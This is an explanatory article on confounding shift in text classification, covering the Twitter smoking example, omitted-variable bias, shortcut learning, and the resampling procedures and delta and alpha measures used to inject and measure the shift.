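# Confounding shift in text classification

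## What confounding shift is

Confounding shift is a mismatch between the data a text classifier learns from and the data it is later used on. It arises when a third variable, such as the writer's gender or the hospital that produced a note, influences the wording of the documents, and the share of positive labels at each value of that variable changes between training and use. Suppose most women in the training data have a certain label. The classifier learns to associate words typical of women with that label, which misleads it if most women in the later data don't have the label. Landeiro and Culotta first studied the problem in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016) and named it in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018).

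### Classifiers, features and labels

A text classifier is a program that assigns documents to categories. It may sort e-mail into spam and ordinary mail, film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or clinical notes by whether they mention drug abuse. A document's category is its label, Y, which is 1 for a positive document and 0 for a negative one.

The program works on a list of numbers, called features and written X, that represents the document. In the simplest scheme, the list has one position for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 if the word occurs in the document and a 0 if it does not. Newer systems use an embedding, a shorter list that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

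Training starts from documents whose labels are already known, usually because people read and marked them. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible. Researchers keep other labelled documents aside as test data to estimate how the classifier will perform in use. Ordinary training assumes that all these documents come from one probability distribution, P(X,Y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) recommends the general name dataset shift for cases where this assumption fails, and confounding shift is one kind of dataset shift.

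### The two conditions

A confounder, written Z, is a variable associated with both the features and the label. The term comes from causal research, where someone studying whether exercise improves health has to account for age, which is related to both. In text classification, a confounder matters because it affects prediction. The term implies no causal claim there, since, as Landeiro and Culotta remark in the 2016 paper, it would be strange to say that using a term causes a person to have a label.

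Landeiro and Culotta's definition has two conditions:

- Z influences both the features and the label, through P(X|Z) and P(Y|Z).
- P(Y|Z) differs between training and use: P_train(Y|Z) ≠ P_test(Y|Z).

For a binary label, P(Y=1|Z) is the positive rate at each value of Z. If Z left no trace in the text, the classifier could not detect it. If the positive rates did not change, words that indicate Z would remain good evidence of Y, and ignoring the confounder would reduce accuracy only slightly. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning in general, calling reliance on confounded associations "not inherently problematic". Such an association can be very stable when both links are natural phenomena, for instance when a genetic condition produces both a disease and a visible sign in a medical image.

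A learned cue can also fail because of a different kind of shift, which the definition does not cover. If a hospital rewrites its note template, the words that used to identify the hospital disappear. This changes P(X|Z) but not P(Y|Z), and the classifier may perform worse as a result.

Recent papers often draw the situation as a graph, X ← Z → Y, with arrows from the confounder Z to the text X and the label Y. *When Prompts Interact* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this graph. Taken literally, it implies that the text carries no information about the label once Z is known, which would make a good classifier impossible. Landeiro and Culotta's graph is better because it also links X to Y, and some words do relate to the label, while others relate only to the confounder.

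### Smokers on Twitter

Landeiro and Culotta illustrate confounding shift with a classifier that predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. By an accident of data collection, 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the training data smoke, so the classifier learns to treat words associated with women as signs of smoking. It is later used on a population where 10% of the women and 50% of the men smoke, and it wrongly labels many of the women as smokers.

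The example changes the overall smoking rate as well as the association between gender and smoking. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall rate falls from 70% to 30%, so even a classifier that ignored gendered words would then predict too many smokers. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) excludes such cases from its theory because a change in P(Y) affects a predictor's error even where no spurious association exists. In the last row of the table below, only the association changes. The counts assume 500 women and 500 men.

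| | Women who smoke | Men who smoke | All smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 450 (90%) | 250 (50%) | 700 (70%) |
| Use, original example | 50 (10%) | 250 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Use, overall rate held fixed | 250 (50%) | 450 (90%) | 700 (70%) |

The association between gender and smoking reverses between training and use. In training, the odds that a woman smokes are 9 to 1 and the odds that a man smokes are even, which gives an odds ratio of 9. In use, the ratio is 1/9 in both versions. Strictly, the definition of confounding shift also covers a fall in smoking among both men and women, because P(Y|Z) would change at both values of Z. Experimenters therefore hold P(Y) and P(Z) constant when they want to isolate the changed association. Landeiro and Culotta did so in 2016, and Sheng and colleagues also make both distributions uniform.

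The table also shows how P(Y|X), the probability that a classifier tries to estimate, can change as a consequence. Imagine a word that 40% of women and 10% of men use, smokers and non-smokers alike. Four out of five people who use it are women. In training, the chance that a user of the word smokes is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82,

well above the overall 0.70. With the rates in the last row it is

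0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58,

well below the same 0.70. A quarter of all users employ the word in both cases, so an analyst who monitored word frequencies would notice nothing.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, put this into a general formula. For the part of the text that does not vary with the label,

P(Y | text) = Σ_z P(Y | Z=z) · P(Z=z | text).

The factor P(Z|text) represents the classifier's ability to infer the confounder from the wording. Even if this ability carries over perfectly to new data, predictions can still be wrong because the other factor has changed. Recognising women's writing reliably, for example, does not protect a classifier from these errors.

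### Neighbouring shifts

Several better-known shifts resemble this one. The table gives each a single meaning.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y∣X) | A classifier of helpful reviews learns mostly from book reviews and then meets mostly shoe reviews; readers would judge any given text as before |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X∣Y) | In an outbreak more clinical notes concern pneumonia, but notes on pneumonia patients read as they always did |
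| Concept drift | P(Y∣X) | Nothing in particular | Moderators tighten their rules, and comments that they used to accept now count as toxic |
| Subpopulation shift | P(Z) | P(X,Y∣Z) | Women go from a third to two thirds of users; women and men each write and smoke as before |
| Confounding shift | P(Y∣Z) | The influence of Z on the wording | Smoking becomes rarer among women and commoner among men |

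The pneumonia case adapts an example from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), in which a hypothetical predictor is trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease and starts flagging 5% of patients in January. During an epidemic, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before, so P(Y|X) also changes under label shift.

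Confounding shift in the smoking example is neither covariate shift nor label shift. Covariate shift requires P(Y|X) to stay the same and label shift requires P(X|Y) to stay the same, but both change here. P(X|Y) changes because 29% of smokers use the gendered word in training and 21% do in the last row of the smoking table. The correction that Lipton and colleagues propose for label shift infers the new P(Y) by assuming that people with a given label still produce the same features, which is false in this example.

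Authors use these names differently. In their 2018 paper, Landeiro and Culotta use "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X) in the introduction and for a change in P(Y) in the review of related work. Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer "concept shift" and restrict it to cases where the distribution of the causes stays the same. Webb, Lee and colleagues treat the two terms as related but separate, and use "concept shift" when a model learned from one distribution has to work on another. From here on, concept drift means any change in P(Y|X), and confounding shift is one possible cause of it.

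Label shift has also been defined inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call it prior probability shift, hold P(X|Y) fixed in their formal definition but P(Y|X) fixed in their closing summary. Tan and colleagues also hold P(Y|X) fixed in their comparison of shifts. That version cannot be right, because if P(Y|X) stays fixed and P(Y) changes, P(X) must have changed, and this is covariate shift.

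The term subpopulation shift has a broad and a narrow use. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply it to any change in the proportions of subpopulations, which can be combinations of an attribute and a label, such as women who smoke. Confounding shift is then a special case, close to "spurious correlations", one of their four basic types. Tan and colleagues use the term only for a change in P(Z) that leaves everything inside each group unchanged. The table follows the narrow use, which separates subpopulation shift from confounding shift, because the two call for different remedies.

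The distinction between subpopulation shift and confounding shift depends on whether the researcher recorded the true confounder or a proxy for it. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, show that a change in how common an unobserved confounder is can alter the relation between the label and an observed proxy. For example, a researcher might guess users' gender from their first names and be right 90% of the time for both sexes. If 90% of women and 50% of men smoke, and half of all users are women, then 86% of the users guessed to be women smoke. If only 10% of users are women, half of those guessed to be women are men, and the figure drops to 70%. The recorded data then show a confounding shift, even though the smoking rates of women and men haven't changed.

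### Why the positive rates move

Labelling is expensive, so training sets are often small enough for an association to arise by chance. Suppose that men and women smoke equally often, at 50%, and a researcher labels 20 of each. The difference between the two observed rates then has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so large differences are common. With 1,000 of each, the standard deviation is about 2 points. An association that arose by chance in the training data will tend to disappear when the classifier is used on new data.

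Sampling can produce much larger differences. Researchers looking for a rare condition often seek out documents likely to mention it (purposive sampling), and they may do so more thoroughly at one source than at another. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) used clinical notes that documented drug abuse in 41.1% of cases at one source and 19.8% at another. They attribute the gap to how the notes were sampled, and doubt that actual rates of drug abuse differed that much. A classifier that learned to tell the two sources apart would have learned something about how the notes were sampled.

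When the confounder is the source of the document, such as a hospital or a dataset, the shift is called provenance shift. Tan and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|Z) between training and use, where Y is the label, Z is the source, and the causal graph stays the same. In one of their examples, one of two hospitals first contributes notes chosen because they probably mention substance abuse, and later sends its ordinary notes. The positive rate there drops, and the classifier overestimates substance abuse at that hospital even if nothing changes at the other. Another example is detecting conversations about a patient's goals for end-of-life care. Palliative specialists record many of these, so their notes have a high positive rate in training. The rate falls if the hospital begins to screen all patients, and it may rise elsewhere if another department opens a wing for care planning.

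Selection can also create an association unintentionally. Veitch and colleagues describe a training set that contains only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror is associated with high ratings in the data. When the classifier is then used on films without that threshold, the association weakens or disappears.

The relation can change in the world, and Landeiro and Culotta consider this the most important cause. For example, a disease may spread to a new population, a new candidate may attract voters with an unusual demographic profile, or a social media topic associated with one political camp this year may be associated with the opposing camp the next. More labelled data from the original period would not help with these changes, though it would remove most of the associations that arise by chance.

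### What the researcher knows, and how the aim differs from fairness

Landeiro and Culotta assume that Z is recorded for every training document but for none of the documents the classifier is used on later. Tan and colleagues assume the same, and also that Z is recorded for the validation data, which researchers use to choose between models. They add that if Z is entirely hidden and has no proxy, nobody can identify a shift in P(Y|Z). Assuming that Z is unavailable in use is natural for gender on social media, but it looks more artificial for hospitals, which generally know where their notes come from. Even so, a hospital that knows the source of a new note would need fresh labels to find the new positive rate at that source.

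Work on fairness in machine learning also tries to limit how much predictions depend on attributes such as gender or ethnicity, and it uses some of the same mathematics. Veitch and colleagues consider predictors whose output would stay the same if Z had been different and the text had changed accordingly. Depending on the causal structure of the data, such a predictor satisfies one of two standard fairness criteria: demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of group membership, or equalized odds, which requires this independence only among people with the same true label.

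Work on confounding shift still differs in purpose from fairness research. Landeiro and Culotta (2016) reject equal predictions across groups as a goal because they expect health status to vary between demographic groups, so a classifier that reported equal rates would be inaccurate. They want a classifier that stays accurate when P(Y|Z) changes. They also point out that most fairness research assumes the protected attribute is known at prediction time, which it cannot be in their setting.

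## How an unrelated word becomes evidence for the label

A learning algorithm has no information about why a word and a label occur together. If a word indicates the confounder and the confounder is correlated with the label, the word predicts the label in the training data, so the algorithm gives it weight. An example with two words and invented numbers is small enough to work out exactly.

Both in training and in use, half of all texts are positive and half have the confounder Z=1. In training, 90% of texts with Z=1 and 10% of texts with Z=0 are positive. In use, these rates are reversed. The word w occurs in 40% of texts with Z=1 and 10% of texts with Z=0, whatever their label. The word g is a genuine cue and occurs in 70% of positive texts and 30% of negative texts, whatever the value of Z. Among texts with the same label and Z, the two words occur independently. If the task were to find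 smokers, w could be a word that women use more than men, and g could be "lighter".

### Omitted-variable bias

Landeiro and Culotta trace the weight on words like w to omitted-variable bias, which social scientists know from regression. Suppose the label y depends linearly on a word x and the confounder z:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε

Here β₁ is what the word contributes once z is known, β₂ is what the confounder contributes, and ε is random error. The confounder is itself related to the word:

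z = δ₀ + δ₁x + τ

Anyone who leaves z out and fits y to x alone in effect substitutes the second equation into the first:

y = (β₀ + β₂δ₀) + (β₁ + β₂δ₁)x + (ε + β₂τ)

The coefficient of the word has changed from β₁ to β₁ + β₂δ₁. The added term, β₂δ₁, is the omitted-variable bias, the product of the confounder's link to the label and its link to the word, so it is zero if either link is zero. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states a similar requirement without assuming a linear model: a spurious correlation arises only if some factor is informative about both the text and the label in the training data.

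For w, β₁ is zero because the word adds no information about the label once Z is known. In training, β₂ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Of the texts that contain w, 80% have Z=1, compared with 40% of those that don't, so δ₁ is 0.4. The bias is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which equals the difference between the positive rates of texts with w (0.74) and texts without it (0.42). When the classifier is used, β₂ becomes −0.8 while δ₁ stays at 0.4, so the bias becomes −0.32 and w becomes evidence against the positive label.

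Few text classifiers are linear regressions, but *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) generalises the formula to models in which the omitted variable can act in any functional form. The bias is still a product, but it has an extra factor, the correlation between the errors that the omission causes on the word side and on the label side. This factor can be zero even when the confounder is strongly linked to both the word and the label. Suppose the youngest and oldest writers favour a word, and the label becomes steadily more common with age. People who use the word can then have the same rate of positive labels as everyone else. This cancellation cannot happen when the confounder has only two values.

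Logistic regression, a standard classifier for word features, models the logarithm of the odds that a document is positive. Its coefficients can change when a variable is added to the model even if there is no confounding, which statisticians call noncollapsibility. Suppose the groups Z=0 and Z=1 are the same size and a word is equally common in both. At Z=0, 25% of texts with the word are positive, compared with 10% of texts without it. At Z=1, the figures are 90% and 75%. The odds ratio is 3 in each group but only 1.83 in the pooled data, where the figures are 57.5% and 42.5%. The difference in positive rates is 15 percentage points in each group and in the pooled data.

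Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, simulated 1,372 combinations of sample size and effect strength, with 1,000 repetitions of each. They found no confounding bias when either of the confounder's links was zero, and the bias grew as either link became stronger. The rule from the linear model therefore also holds in logistic regression, but the change in a word's weight when Z is added to the model is not a reliable measure of the bias, because it can include a noncollapsibility effect. The simulations showed no such effect for inputs that, like w, had no effect of their own. In the example, w has a logistic weight of 1.37 when the model omits Z and 0 when it includes Z. A model fitted to the later data without Z would give w a weight of −1.37.

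### The prediction decomposition

The formula of Tan and colleagues for the part of a text that does not vary with the label applies to w. It follows from the law of total probability,

P(Y | w) = Σ_z P(Y | Z=z, w) · P(Z=z | w),

because P(Y|Z,w) equals P(Y|Z) for a word that adds nothing about the label once Z is known. Tan and colleagues call the first factor, P(Y|Z), the provenance mechanism and the second, P(Z|w), the inference mechanism. In the example, the probability that a text with w is positive is

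0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 in training,

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 in use.

The values 0.8 and 0.2 are the same in both lines because they depend only on how often each group uses the word and how large each group is, and neither has changed. If the mix of groups also changed, the second factor would change.

The second factor changes between training and use for words that depend on the label. In training, 66% of the texts that contain g have Z=1, because g is common in positive texts and most positive texts have Z=1. In use, only 34% do. The decomposition therefore covers only the misleading part of a text, so a complete account of a classifier must also include the genuine cues.

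### The best classifier for the training data

The table gives the expected number of texts with each combination of words, for 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative documents.

| Words in the text | Training, positive | Training, negative | Use, positive | Use, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g and w | 259 | 39 | 91 | 111 |
| g only | 441 | 261 | 609 | 189 |
| w only | 111 | 91 | 39 | 259 |
| Neither | 189 | 609 | 261 | 441 |

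The most accurate rule for the training distribution predicts the majority label in each row, so it predicts positive if g or w appears. It is right for 1,420 of 2,000 documents (71%) in training and 1,180 (59%) in use. A rule that uses only g is right for 70% in both cases.

The two rules differ only on texts that contain w without g. Labeling these texts positive classifies 20 more documents correctly in training, which raises accuracy by one percentage point, but 220 fewer in use, which lowers it by eleven points. The learning algorithm worked correctly, because no other rule based on these two words is more accurate on the training distribution.

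More training data from the same distribution does not help, and it can make the classifier more likely to adopt the rule that later fails. In a sample of 200 documents, about 20 contain w without g, and most of those may well be negative by chance. A classifier that goes by the majority would then ignore w. In a sample of 20,000, there are about 2,000 such documents, and most of them are almost certainly positive, so the same classifier would treat w as evidence for the positive label.

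Ordinary validation doesn't expose the problem either. If the researcher sets aside some of the training documents to compare the two rules, the rule that uses w scores 71% and the other scores 70%. Tan and colleagues observed a related problem in neural networks that they trained on documents from several sources. Throughout training, the networks did better on test data that kept the original association than on data that reversed it. Across five runs with different random seeds, scores on the first kind of data poorly predicted scores on the second.

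A researcher who has recorded the confounder Z can look for the fault by measuring validation accuracy separately for each combination of label and Z. In the example, the rule that uses w is right for 82% of positive texts with Z=1, 73% of positive texts with Z=0, 63% of negative texts with Z=0, and only 42% of negative texts with Z=1. The rule that uses only g is right for 70% of texts in all four groups. These accuracies are the same in training and in use. The overall accuracy of the rule that uses w falls in use because negative texts with Z=1, where it does worst, grow from 5% to 45% of all documents.

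### When the confounder leaves little trace

If w were equally common at both values of Z, δ₁ would be zero and the word would be uninformative about the label. The next table varies only the share of Z=1 texts that contain w, so the share among Z=0 texts stays at 10%.

| Share of Z=1 texts with w | Best rule for the training data | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Positive if g appears | 70% | 70% |
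| 20% | Positive if g appears | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | Positive if g or w appears | 71% | 59% |
| 80% | Positive if w appears | 78% | 22% |

The word w reduces accuracy only if it occurs in at least 30% of the Z=1 texts. Below that, it is too weak to overrule the absence of g, but the estimated probabilities are still wrong. When w occurs in 20% of the Z=1 texts, a text with both words has an 80% chance of being positive in training and a 57% chance in use. This matters to anyone who ranks documents by probability or adds the probabilities up to estimate how common the label is.

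At 80%, the best rule ignores the genuine cue. A single word is unlikely to mark a confounder this clearly, but a classifier can combine faint traces of gender or hospital from many words into a confident guess. If the text revealed Z with certainty, the best rule would predict the label that is more common at that value of Z. Its accuracy would be 90% in training and 10% in use.

### When the genuine cue is very strong

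A better genuine cue also limits the harm. With w's rates back at 40% and 10%, suppose g occurs in more than 74% of positive texts and, symmetrically, in fewer than 26% of negative ones. Then w never changes the best rule's decision. If g occurred in every positive text and no negative text, w would not affect the probabilities either.

Landeiro and Culotta describe a case where the text gave weak clues to a confounder and strong clues to the label. They classified Yelp reviews as favourable or unfavourable, with the reviewer's gender as one of the confounders. Without a shift, the classifier reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.95. A separate classifier for inferring gender from the reviews scored only 0.64. A large shift in the association between gender and sentiment had very little effect on accuracy. Because the weak gender clues and strong sentiment clues occurred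 together, the result doesn't show how much each one protected the classifier.

These calculations describe the best possible classifier, and training on a finite sample may produce a different one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), using artificial data in which one feature determined the label completely. A second feature, the shortcut, agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples, and its values were ten times as large. The other 298 features were random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on the test data, even though the first feature alone would have given 100%.

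When a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient-based training tends towards the smallest weights that put every example at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. Because the shortcut has large values, a small weight on it is enough for the 90% of examples where it agrees with the label. The classifier fits the remaining examples through chance patterns in the noise, which do not recur in new data. Word indicators are all 0 or 1, so no single word has this advantage of scale, but a group of words can have it. A hundred words that each marked the confounder perfectly would be equivalent to one feature with values ten times as large.

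This failure has a different cause from the one in the two-word example, and different checks reveal it. Puli and colleagues prove their result for data with many features relative to the number of exceptions to the shortcut. With far more exceptions than features, chance patterns could no longer fit them all, so more training data should help. Validation is also more informative than in the two-word example. The classifier was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others, which implies about 84% accuracy on new data where the shortcut agrees with the label as often as in training. That is well below its perfect training accuracy, but a researcher who doesn't know that a perfect cue exists could easily attribute the gap to ordinary overfitting.

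A genuine cue can also be harder to learn because it is more complex. "Good" and "bad" reverse meaning after "not", so a classifier has to learn a combination of words, whereas a marker of the confounder is informative by itself. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse an abstract version of this problem. The label depends on whether two features agree, and neither is informative alone. A third feature usually matches the label. They prove that a two-layer neural network learns the third feature first, which then suppresses learning of the real rule. Accuracy approaches 100% where the third feature matches the label and 0% where it doesn't. Memorisation cannot explain this result, because the network sees new examples at every step.

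*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a plausible mechanism. Once a model uses a shortcut to fit most examples confidently, its error on them is close to zero, so training on them does little to make the model learn anything else. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers a narrower case, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. For a constant share, they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut.

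A classifier can also rely less on spurious cues than its training data would allow. *UNMASK* (2026), which proposes a method for finding such cues in text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with the label from the possibly smaller set that the model uses. An association in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether a classifier relies on the confounder, and the test may show that it doesn't.

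### Words that carry both kinds of evidence

The words w and g are pure cases. Many real words depend on both the confounder and the label, and for these words omitted-variable bias distorts a coefficient that should not be zero. Suppose a third word, v, occurs at these rates:

| | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Z=1 | 40% | 50% |
| Z=0 | 10% | 20% |

Within each group, v is more common in negative texts, so it is evidence against the positive label. In the training data, however, 62% of the texts that contain v are positive, because both v and positive labels are common at Z=1. The figure is 22% in use, and would be 42% if the labels and the confounder were unrelated. This reversal between the groups and the pooled data is called Simpson's paradox. Landeiro and Culotta found it in the word weights fitted to their Twitter data.

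The bias can also hide a genuine cue. If the positive rates in training were two thirds at Z=1 and one third at Z=0, v would occur in 30% of both positive and negative texts. A researcher who screened words by their correlation with the label would discard v. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy grammar and a causal model. Changing a word can leave the label unchanged even if the two are correlated, and can change the label even if they are not. Since nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree, Eisenstein argues that only domain knowledge can identify the correlations that threaten robustness. In the two-word example, both w and g correlate with the label in training, and those correlations alone do not show that one will reverse and the other will hold.

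Negation words show this difficulty in real data. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers who wrote sentences for the training data often used negation to produce contradictions, so "not" and similar words predict contradiction more strongly in that data than in ordinary text. But "not" can also change a sentence's meaning so that it contradicts the other, and a classifier that ignored it would make obvious mistakes. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which are partly spurious and partly relevant to the label, are more common in language tasks than purely spurious ones. It criticises the main results of Veitch and colleagues for assuming purely spurious correlations.

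Deleting every word that indicates the confounder would safely remove w, but it would also discard the information v gives about the label. The two-word example is simple to correct because w and g are separate words. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that in real text, the features that indicate the label may be impossible to separate from those that indicate the confounder.

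## How the shift is injected and measured

Few datasets contain a confounding shift whose size is known in advance, so researchers usually create one by choosing which documents go into the training and test sets. Landeiro and Culotta devised the procedure, and later studies of clinical notes follow it with small changes.

### The resampling procedure

The experimenter needs documents whose label Y and confounder Z are both known. If each variable has two values, every document falls into one of four cells, such as positive documents with Z=1. The procedure then has six steps:

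1. Divide the documents into a training pool and a test pool. Tan and colleagues also keep all documents from one person in the same pool.
2. Choose P(Y=1) and P(Z=1), and use the same values for both sets.
3. Choose the positive rate at Z=1 in each set. These rates are the training bias and the test bias, both written b.
4. Calculate the share of each set that must come from each cell.
5. Draw documents at random from each cell in those proportions, never taking the same one twice.
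6. Train the classifier, test it, and repeat with new draws. Landeiro and Culotta average over five draws for each pair of biases.

The experimenter never alters a label or a word. If p stands for P(Z=1) and q for P(Y=1), the shares in step 4 are:

| | Z=1 | Z=0 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | pb | q − pb |
| Negative | p(1 − b) | 1 − p − q + pb |

Landeiro and Culotta illustrate the sampling with 100 Twitter users, 25 for each combination of gender (the confounder) and city (the label). They want 30% of the men in the training set and 90% of the men in the test set to live in New York, while both sets stay half male and half New Yorker. The largest sets that meet these conditions, to the nearest whole user, are:

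| | All users | Training set (b = 0.3) | Test set (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, New York | 25 | 11 | 25 |
| Men, Los Angeles | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| Women, New York | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| Women, Los Angeles | 25 | 11 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 56 |

Keeping P(Y) constant removes the effect of a change in the overall rate of Y, which complicated the original smoking example. Keeping P(Z) constant rules out another explanation for a drop in accuracy, which is that more of the notes come from a hospital whose notes are harder to classify.

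The constraint also means that the two positive rates must move in opposite directions. For example, raising the share of New Yorkers among men from 30% to 90% requires lowering the share among women from 70% to 10%. The design therefore cannot reproduce a case where one hospital changes how it selects notes and the other does not, since the overall positive rate would change.

### What the sampling costs

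If all cells in the pool are the same size and b is at least 0.5, the largest possible sample is 1/(2b) of the documents, so even an extreme bias discards at most half of them. Real pools are rarely so even, and a shortage of documents in one cell can cause much larger losses. Tan and colleagues kept 2,162 of 4,405 clinical notes in a drug abuse dataset, and only 8,207 of 447,998 online comments.

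The loss of clinical notes can be traced to a shortage of positive notes from one of the two sources, a database of intensive care patients, which had only 371. Tan and colleagues used 80% of their sample for training and validation, with a bias of 0.2, so 10% of those notes had to be positive notes from this database. In their most extreme test set, with a bias of 0.91, the share was 45%. Together, the two sets required about 370 of these notes, almost all that were available.

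If the experimenter always takes the largest possible sample, the training set shrinks as the bias grows, and a classifier may do worse simply because it was trained on fewer documents. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, avoided this by always using 2,000 training notes and 500 test notes. This made many combinations impossible. Their grid combined 17 values for the mix of sources with 201 for the test shift, and they could draw valid samples for 1,287 of the 3,417 combinations.

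### Delta and alpha

Landeiro and Culotta measure the size of a shift by the correlation difference,

delta = r_train − r_test,

where r is the correlation between Y and Z. A negative delta means that the correlation is lower in training than in testing. One sentence in their 2018 paper has this the wrong way round: it describes delta = −0.6 as a case where the training correlation is much higher. Anyone reading the paper's plots should go by the definition.

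Ding and colleagues use the prevalence ratio instead,

alpha = P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0),

which they calculate separately for the training set and the test set. The logarithm of alpha is more convenient, because it is zero when the two rates are equal, and doubling or halving the ratio moves it by the same distance. The size of the shift is then the difference between log alpha in training and in testing. Tan and colleagues write "log" without a base but equate −0.6 with a ratio of about 1 to 4, which implies base 10.

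The two measures are easy to convert when half of the documents are positive and half have Z=1. The positive rate at Z=0 must then be 1 − b, so

r = b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1 and alpha = b/(1 − b).

| b | r | alpha | log10 alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.11 | −0.95 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.43 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.60 |
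| 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.95 |

The values of r and log10 alpha happen to be almost equal at b = 0.2 and b = 0.8. Tan and colleagues train at log10 alpha = −0.6 and run their main shifted test at 0.6, so b goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and delta is −1.2. The 100-user illustration has the same delta.

These conversions fail when the label or the confounder is unbalanced. Suppose two sources are the same size, and 2% of documents from one and 1% from the other are positive. Alpha is 2, which would give a correlation of 0.33 in balanced data but gives only 0.04 here. An unbalanced confounder also limits the correlation. About 18% of the films in Landeiro and Culotta's review data are horror films. If the same share of reviews concern horror films and half of all reviews are favourable, moving b between 0.1 and 0.9 changes r only between about −0.37 and 0.37, so delta cannot go beyond 0.75 in either direction.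 Their plot for film reviews ends at 0.7, while their plot for Twitter users, whose data are balanced, extends to 1.6.

Fully describing a shift requires both its size and its starting point. Delta is 0.4 when the bias goes from 0.9 to 0.7, and also when it goes from 0.6 to 0.4. In the two-word example, the best classifier for a training bias of 0.9 uses the spurious word w, so its accuracy falls from 71% to 68% when the bias shifts to 0.7. The best classifier for a training bias of 0.6 ignores w, so it loses no accuracy when the bias shifts to 0.4.

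### Predicting accuracy from four numbers

Because the experimenter draws documents at random within each cell, the wording in a cell is the same at every bias, apart from sampling error. In symbols, P(X|Y,Z) is fixed. Once a classifier has been trained, its accuracy in each cell is therefore also fixed. Let A(y,z) be its accuracy on documents with label y and confounder value z. Its overall accuracy is the average of the four cell accuracies, weighted by each cell's share of the test set:

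accuracy = Σ P_test(Y=y, Z=z) · A(y,z), summed over the four cells.

With balanced marginals, two of the cells have a share of b/2 and the other two have (1 − b)/2, which gives

accuracy = b · [A(1,1) + A(0,0)]/2 + (1 − b) · [A(1,0) + A(0,1)]/2.

This is a straight line in b. In the two-word example, the rule that predicts positive if g or w appears had accuracies of 0.82 and 0.63 in the first pair of cells and 0.73 and 0.42 in the second, so its line is

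accuracy = 0.725b + 0.575(1 − b) = 0.575 + 0.15b,

or 71% at the training bias of 0.9 and 59% at 0.1. With unbalanced marginals the line has a different slope but is still straight, since every share in the first table of this section is linear in b.

Four numbers thus predict a trained classifier's accuracy under any shift that doesn't change the wording within cells. Testing at a dozen different biases adds no further information about its accuracy, because each test set mixes documents from the same four cells in different proportions. The formula also covers shifts that the sampling constraints exclude. For example, if the positive rate at Z=1 drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and the rate at Z=0 stays at 0.1, the rule is right for 63% of texts.

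By the formula, a shift can also improve accuracy. At a test bias of 1, the same rule would be right for 72.5% of texts, more than at the training bias, because the spurious word predicts the label even better there. Tan and colleagues tested only one training direction, and they recommend simulating shifts in both directions.

A balanced test set is best for estimating the four accuracies. In a balanced set of 200 documents, each cell has 50, and an accuracy near 0.42 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. At a bias of 0.9, the two smallest cells have only 10 documents each, and the standard error in those cells is about 16 points.

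All of this applies to one trained classifier. Training again at a different bias produces a new classifier with its own four accuracies. In Landeiro and Culotta's plots of accuracy against delta, each point averages over every pair of biases with the same difference. With nine biases from 0.1 to 0.9, nine pairs have a delta of zero, including one whose classifier was trained on unbiased data. Only one pair has a delta of 1.6, and its classifier was trained on strongly biased data. The curves therefore compare different classifiers as well as different shifts, and they need not be straight.

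### Comparing the measures

Researchers summarise performance under shift in several ways, and the choice can change the conclusion. The next table applies five common scores to the two-word example. AUPRC requires a ranking, so the first classifier ranks texts by the probabilities it would learn in training, and the second ranks texts with g above texts without it.

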